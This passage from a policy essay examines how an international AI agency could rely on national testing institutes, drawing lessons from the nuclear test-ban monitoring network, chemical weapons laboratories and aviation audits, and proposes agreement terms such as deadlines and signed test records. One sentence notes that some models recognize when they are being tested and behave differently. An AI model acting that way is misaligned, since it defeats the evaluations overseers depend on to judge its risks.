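The conclusion therefore holds for unreleased models, where the agency would have almost no substitute for what a host withheld, but not for open-weight models. For closed models sold to the public, the agency would normally be reasonably well informed but could suddenly lose its evidence.

### Readings and judgements

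A monitoring station sends standard measurements. Two properly calibrated seismometers on the same spot produce nearly the same record, and a station can do the same job for twenty years. An AI evaluation is less standardized because it depends on choices, and even small ones can change the result a great deal.

Suppose a model completes a certain hacking task in 10 percent of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10 percent. If the tester allows ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the first to one who would trigger an alarm by failing. Better tools or a larger budget can raise the score further, so a low score may mean only that the testers did not try very hard. Testers also face a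 problem that seismologists do not, because some models recognize that they are in a test and behave differently.

This gives a government an option that station hosts mostly lack. It can let its institute run an easy test on the model and send the agency a truthful report of that test. The agency could not tell from a digital signature on the report that the tasks were too easy.

The CTBTO's analysts in Vienna also use judgement when they prepare their bulletins, but any signatory can check the raw data and disagree. The equivalent for AI would be complete transcripts of a model's attempts. These might contain a working method for attacking a power grid, so an institute could hardly send them to some 150 governments, as the CTBTO does with its recordings. The agency would often have to accept a summary or examine the transcripts on the institute's premises.

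Results also go out of date quickly. Through most of 2025, the British institute measured the gap between open and closed models on hacking tasks at 6 to 10 months, but its later figure was 4 to 7 months. Tests become obsolete too, because a task that every new model completes no longer distinguishes between them. If an agency spent five years agreeing on a manual, as treaty bodies easily can, the manual might describe tests no longer worth running.

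Shared software reduces some of this variation. Several national institutes already use Inspect, so they could run the same tasks with the same settings. They would still have to agree on which tasks test for which dangers, and how well a model must perform on them to cause concern.

### Stations are in the treaty, institutes are not

Russia's stations stayed on the test-ban treaty's list even after Moscow revoked its ratification. National AI institutes are not listed in any comparable treaty. The British institute is part of a government department, so a minister could presumably reorganize or close it without asking any other country, and perhaps without a vote in Parliament.

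The American centre shows how quickly such a body can change. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to the Taiwanese report *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (TechNews, 2026). At the end of September, Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). This probably explains the centre's latest name. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

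A new name may not matter, since the testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI outlasted the first renaming and the British institute was still citing the centre as a fellow technical authority in October. The transfer of staff is more worrying. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says that the three officials would report to two White House figures who had been invited six months earlier to help run the centre. One of them is Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office asked the companies in September to keep their models from the British. An agency that relied on the centre's results would be relying on an official who also helps decide which foreigners may test the models. The Russian Defence Ministry had a similar double role in the Nyonoksa case.

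An advantage of having no fixed list is that if an institute closed or stopped cooperating, an AI agency could replace it with one in Canada or Japan. The CTBTO cannot give the empty places that were almost certainly meant for India to a more willing country. But an AI agency could not find a substitute for an American model it was unable to test, and a new partner in Tokyo would still need permission from somebody in Washington to test one.

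## Agreement terms that would limit host control of AI evaluations

No contract could have stopped the White House from asking American companies to keep new models away from British testers. But an international AI agency can decide what a government must promise before the agency recognises its institute. Recognition means formally accepting the institute's results, much as the test-ban organisation in Vienna accepts data from certified stations. The monitoring network's problems suggest seven terms the agency could require.

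| Weakness in the monitoring network | Term for an AI agency | Tried elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty's duty to send data does not bind yet | Duties that start at signature | Yes, in some station agreements |
| Certified stations had no operating contract | A contract before recognition | No, inferred from China's case |
| The public cannot see which stations are silent | A public record of what each institute delivers | Partly, for chemical weapons laboratories |
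| Hosts have no date by which they must answer | A deadline, with an agreed consequence for silence | Yes, in chemical weapons inspections and aviation audits |
| The secretariat says little about outages | Freedom to report gaps publicly | Partly, in the same two fields |
| A signature does not cover how staff made a measurement | Signed test records as well as conclusions | For station data, but not for AI tests |
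| Nobody can replace a station without the host's consent | A standing right to appoint a substitute | Yes, for laboratories |

### Before the agency relies on an institute

Under CTBTO's template, a facility agreement can take effect either when both sides sign it or when the host reports that it has met its national requirements. According to CTBTO's list, 16 of the 42 agreements in force, including those with Canada, Norway and South Africa, took effect the day they were signed. An AI agency could also ask for agreements that take effect on signature. Those agreements should omit the template's words "as necessary", which qualify the host's duty to operate its stations before the treaty takes effect.

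The drawback is that a government may promise more than its law allows it to deliver. CTBTO's *National Implementation Measures* (2012) reports that a signed facility agreement did not always exempt the secretariat from taxes and customs duties, because the host often needed a new law as well. Britain would have a similar problem if it promised results on unreleased models, since its institute depends on the companies' goodwill to test them. The obligation would therefore have to cover only what the institute itself controls, namely its test plans, records and finished results. A government might still refuse to accept the obligation before its rivals did.

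An operating contract should come before certification. In China certification came first, and five stations then sent no data for about a year while the two sides negotiated the contract. CTBTO's template has the same weakness, because the stage in which the host operates the station begins only after the station is certified and the commission has adopted a budget for it.

As early as 2001, a working group of the commission's member states concluded that it was not legally sound to keep paying for certified stations without any legal arrangement. The commission settled for interim arrangements. The secretariat had also used exchanges of letters to start site surveys and building work quickly, but by 2012 it considered the letters inadequate in the long term. Some expressed little more than the host's willingness to let the secretariat in.

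An AI agency that required a contract before recognising an institute would start more slowly, and it might have to leave a willing institute unrecognised while lawyers argued about payment. In the meantime, it could accept the institute's results on trial, labelled as coming from an unrecognised institute. A government might refuse to agree to a contract first because its bargaining position is strongest just after the agency has announced that the institute is part of its network.

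### When a result is late

CTBTO's template requires station staff to answer the organisation's questions "as soon as practicable" but sets no deadline. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for delays in approving inspectors. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends each member a list of proposed inspectors. Each inspector counts as accepted unless the government objects in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list. This prevents stalling, but the government may still reject anyone without giving a reason. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the OPCW's head must take the matter to its Executive Council.

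The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that audits how well governments oversee airline safety, has used a deadline backed by publicity to get states to disclose their audit results. At a conference in March 2006, national aviation chiefs agreed to publish the results by 23 March 2008, after which ICAO would list the states that had missed the date (ICAO, *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency*, 2006). About 70 states gave permission for publication at the conference, and Flight Safety Foundation (2007) counted 87 out of 189 by the end of the year. By mid-2008 every member had agreed (AeroSafety World, 2008).

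The threat of being named probably helped, but the governments had also won a large concession. Each could publish a one-page chart instead of its full report, and the full reports that were published averaged 152 pages. Of the 28 states with results online that July, half had posted only the chart, and another 47 had said they would do the same. Australia and the United Kingdom were among the 47, although both had released a full summary in the previous round. FlightGlobal reports that six African states, Panama and Cuba had argued for keeping the results from the public because they feared hurting their airlines or tourism. A government with a valuable AI company would similarly worry about hurting that company.

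An AI agency's deadline would have to be much shorter than these. A 30-day deadline would be useless for a model released 30 days after the US government first gets it. One workable rule would require the result a week before the planned release. If nothing arrived, the agency would list the model as untested and ask another institute to test it. Test software breaks and companies change models during evaluations, so an institute should be able to get one extension by explaining the problem in writing. Few governments would accept a harsher rule that treated an untested model as if it had failed, since a fault at the institute could then block a product.

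Outsiders can tell whether an institute has missed a deadline only if they know what is due and when. Each institute would therefore have to register a test before starting it, and the agency would publish the due date and the date the result arrived. The OPCW already publishes something similar about the national laboratories it designates to analyse samples. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, with their grades in recent proficiency tests. To qualify, a laboratory needs three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests. Four laboratories were suspended, presumably those in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, which were the only ones with a grade below B.

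The OPCW's list includes military laboratories in China and Russia, both with good grades, so powerful governments will sometimes accept public grades for sensitive institutions. But the grades come from practice samples, and the OPCW does not disclose which laboratory works on which real case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. A record of AI evaluations would have to cover the real work, and an entry could reveal that a company has an unannounced model. Code numbers would hide the name until release, though rivals might still guess it. Industry could object strongly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

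The agency would also need to be free to make statements between regular updates of the record. Under the chemical weapons annex, inspectors may note in their report that a host refused an interview or would not let staff answer a question. ICAO goes further in its audit agreement, in which states accept that it will flag serious safety concerns they do not fix quickly. But ICAO keeps its security audits confidential because it believes publishing the weaknesses could help attackers. An AI agency could follow both practices by announcing when a result is missing but keeping the content of the tests confidential.

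The public learned of the White House's request in September 2026 from the press. Stan reports that Henry de Zoete, who heads the British institute, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's new model. An international official might have kept quiet to protect the relationship. A clause requiring the agency to announce every gap after a fixed number of days would make such announcements routine. The wording should be "not received" rather than "withheld", because a missing result may have an innocent cause, like the broken cable at Diego Garcia. Governments may still dislike the clause, since journalists would ask them why a result was missing.

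### Test records and substitute evaluators

To judge how hard an institute's testers tried, the agency would need the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the model version and a transcript of each attempt. Software could sign these records as the test runs.

Monitoring stations already digitally sign their data, and chemical weapons inspectors have a right to inspect any records they consider relevant. No one has tried combining these two measures for AI tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the general point that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part. A signature, for example, would not show that the tested model was the one the company later sold. An institute that tests a closed model on the developer's servers cannot compute a hash of its weights, so the developer would have to vouch for the version.

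A host might refuse to send evaluation transcripts to the agency because they may contain working attacks or a company's secrets. The agency could instead let the institute keep the transcripts and ask it to send a signed hash of each one immediately. Inspectors could later read the transcripts at the institute and check them against the hashes. This would reveal any missing or altered transcript without the agency having to hold dangerous material. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue more broadly that physical access can often make up for verification technology that does not exist yet. However, the host would control access to the institute, so the agreement would need to set a deadline for letting inspectors in.

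The right to appoint a substitute has good precedents in laboratory work. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* lets the secretariat certify further laboratories with the Executive Council's agreement, though it has no such rule for stations. The OPCW stops sending real samples to a suspended laboratory. It also avoids relying on a single laboratory. Its inspectors divide a sample into eight portions: one for the inspected state, two for analysis on site and five in reserve. If the organisation decides on further off-site analysis, it sends portions to at least two independent accredited laboratories, according to the OPCW.

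This works because the OPCW holds the sample. The equivalent for AI would be for the agency to hold a copy of the model's weights, which developers have good reason to refuse. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, said in October that even the AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. An agency with less money and more member governments would probably be an easier target. Without a copy, the right to appoint a substitute is useful only if the developer and its government have agreed in advance to admit the substitute.

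Private auditors might fill some gaps. Leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These auditors will already be inside the companies, which is an advantage in an emergency. But a company can choose an undemanding auditor, so the agency would want to approve the auditors itself and receive their records directly. It would also have to pay some evaluators to stay available for work that might never be needed.

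### Twenty models and two institutes

Suppose the agency wants results on 20 models. Institute A alone can test 8 of them, institute B alone can test 5, and both can test the other 7. Each institute has one access agreement for each model it can test, so A has 15 agreements and B has 12, for a total of 27.

If institute A stops testing, 8 models (40 percent) go untested, compared with 5 (25 percent) if institute B stops. Having two institutes test every model would take 13 more agreements, 8 for B to test the models only A tests now and 5 for A to test the models only B tests. An agency that could not negotiate that many should start with the 8 for B, because they cover more of the models that have only one tester.

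| Arrangement | Agreements | Untested if A stops | Untested if B stops | Untested if one government bars both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing access | 27 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| B can also test A's 8 models | 35 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Both can test every model | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The last column doesn't change. If both institutes need the same government's permission, the extra agreements protect the agency only against trouble at one of the institutes.

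Suppose, for illustration, that each institute is out of action 10 percent of the time, independently of the other. Under existing access, 13 models depend on one institute and 7 have two, so an average of about 1.4 models (13 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.01) have no institute available to test them. With two institutes for every model, the average falls to 0.2 (20 × 0.01). If one government also bars both institutes 5 percent of the time, that alone leaves an average of one model untested (20 × 0.05), five times as many as the institutes' own failures. Adding a third or fourth institute under the same government's control would not reduce that average.

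The events of September 2026 came close to this. An American official described the White House's request as the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". The American testing centre kept its access, so the agency would nominally still have had one institute. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wanted to keep a result from the agency could then have stopped the British from testing the model and told its own centre not to share the result.

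Britain got its access back after its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes, according to Butcher. An international agency would have to persuade a member government to lobby on its behalf. When it plans for failures, it should therefore count how many governments would have to refuse before a model went untested. For an unreleased American model, a refusal by the US government alone would be enough, however many institutes have signed up. Only a contract signed by the US government could change this.

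### Strict terms and missing governments

The United States and China may well refuse to sign an agreement with these terms. Neither has a facility agreement with the CTBTO, and Russia signed one only after negotiating terms that suited it better. ICAO got every member to agree to publication partly by letting each decide how much to publish. An agency that demanded all seven terms at once might get strong agreements with Canada, Norway and Japan but no results on the models that worry people most.

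On coverage alone, a loose agreement is often better than none. Suppose institute A would deliver results on 80 percent of the 8 models that only it can test under loose terms, or 6.4 on average, and on all 8 under strict terms, but its government might not sign the strict terms. Strict terms would then give more coverage on average only if the chance that the government signs is above 80 percent, and few people would put it that high for Washington or Beijing.

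This calculation assumes that the missing results are a random selection, but a government is more likely to withhold the alarming ones. If one of the 8 models is dangerous and A's government withholds that result, the agency receives seven reassuring reports. It could mistake these for a clean record, which may leave it worse off than if it had received no reports. Loose terms are therefore much more dangerous when the agency cannot say publicly that a result is missing.

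Another argument for starting with loose terms is that the agency can tighten them later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, got its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. But that agreement followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliged most of its members to accept inspections, and an AI agency could not count on a similar treaty.

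The CTBTO's experience is less encouraging. It began work under letters and interim arrangements because it needed stations quickly. In most years between 2000 and 2010 it concluded only one or two facility agreements, and in a 2012 note it described the secretariat's efforts in that period as very limited. It kept building and certifying stations anyway, so hosts that had not signed still received equipment and maintenance. Where a host had no agreement in force, or had not passed the laws needed to carry it out, customs held up equipment for anywhere from several months to more than a year.

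An agency that waits may therefore come to depend on a host before it has any terms, which is a strong reply to the participation objection. But this supports early terms more than strict ones. A contract before recognition, a public record and the freedom to say that a result has not arrived would place little burden on a cooperative government, and they depend mostly on the agency's own conduct. The agency should insist on these three from the first day, even if it loses a few members. It could bargain over transcripts, substitutes and the length of deadlines, and accept weaker versions from the governments it most needs.

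Recognition of an institute could also expire every two years unless both sides renew it. OPCW laboratories already keep their status only by continuing to pass tests. With an institute in Britain or Japan, expiry would give the agency a regular chance to ask for better terms, because it could find another partner. The threat to switch partners would be much less credible against the United States, since dropping the American institute would hurt the agency more than it hurt Washington. The agency will probably never get better terms for that institute once it starts relying on the results.
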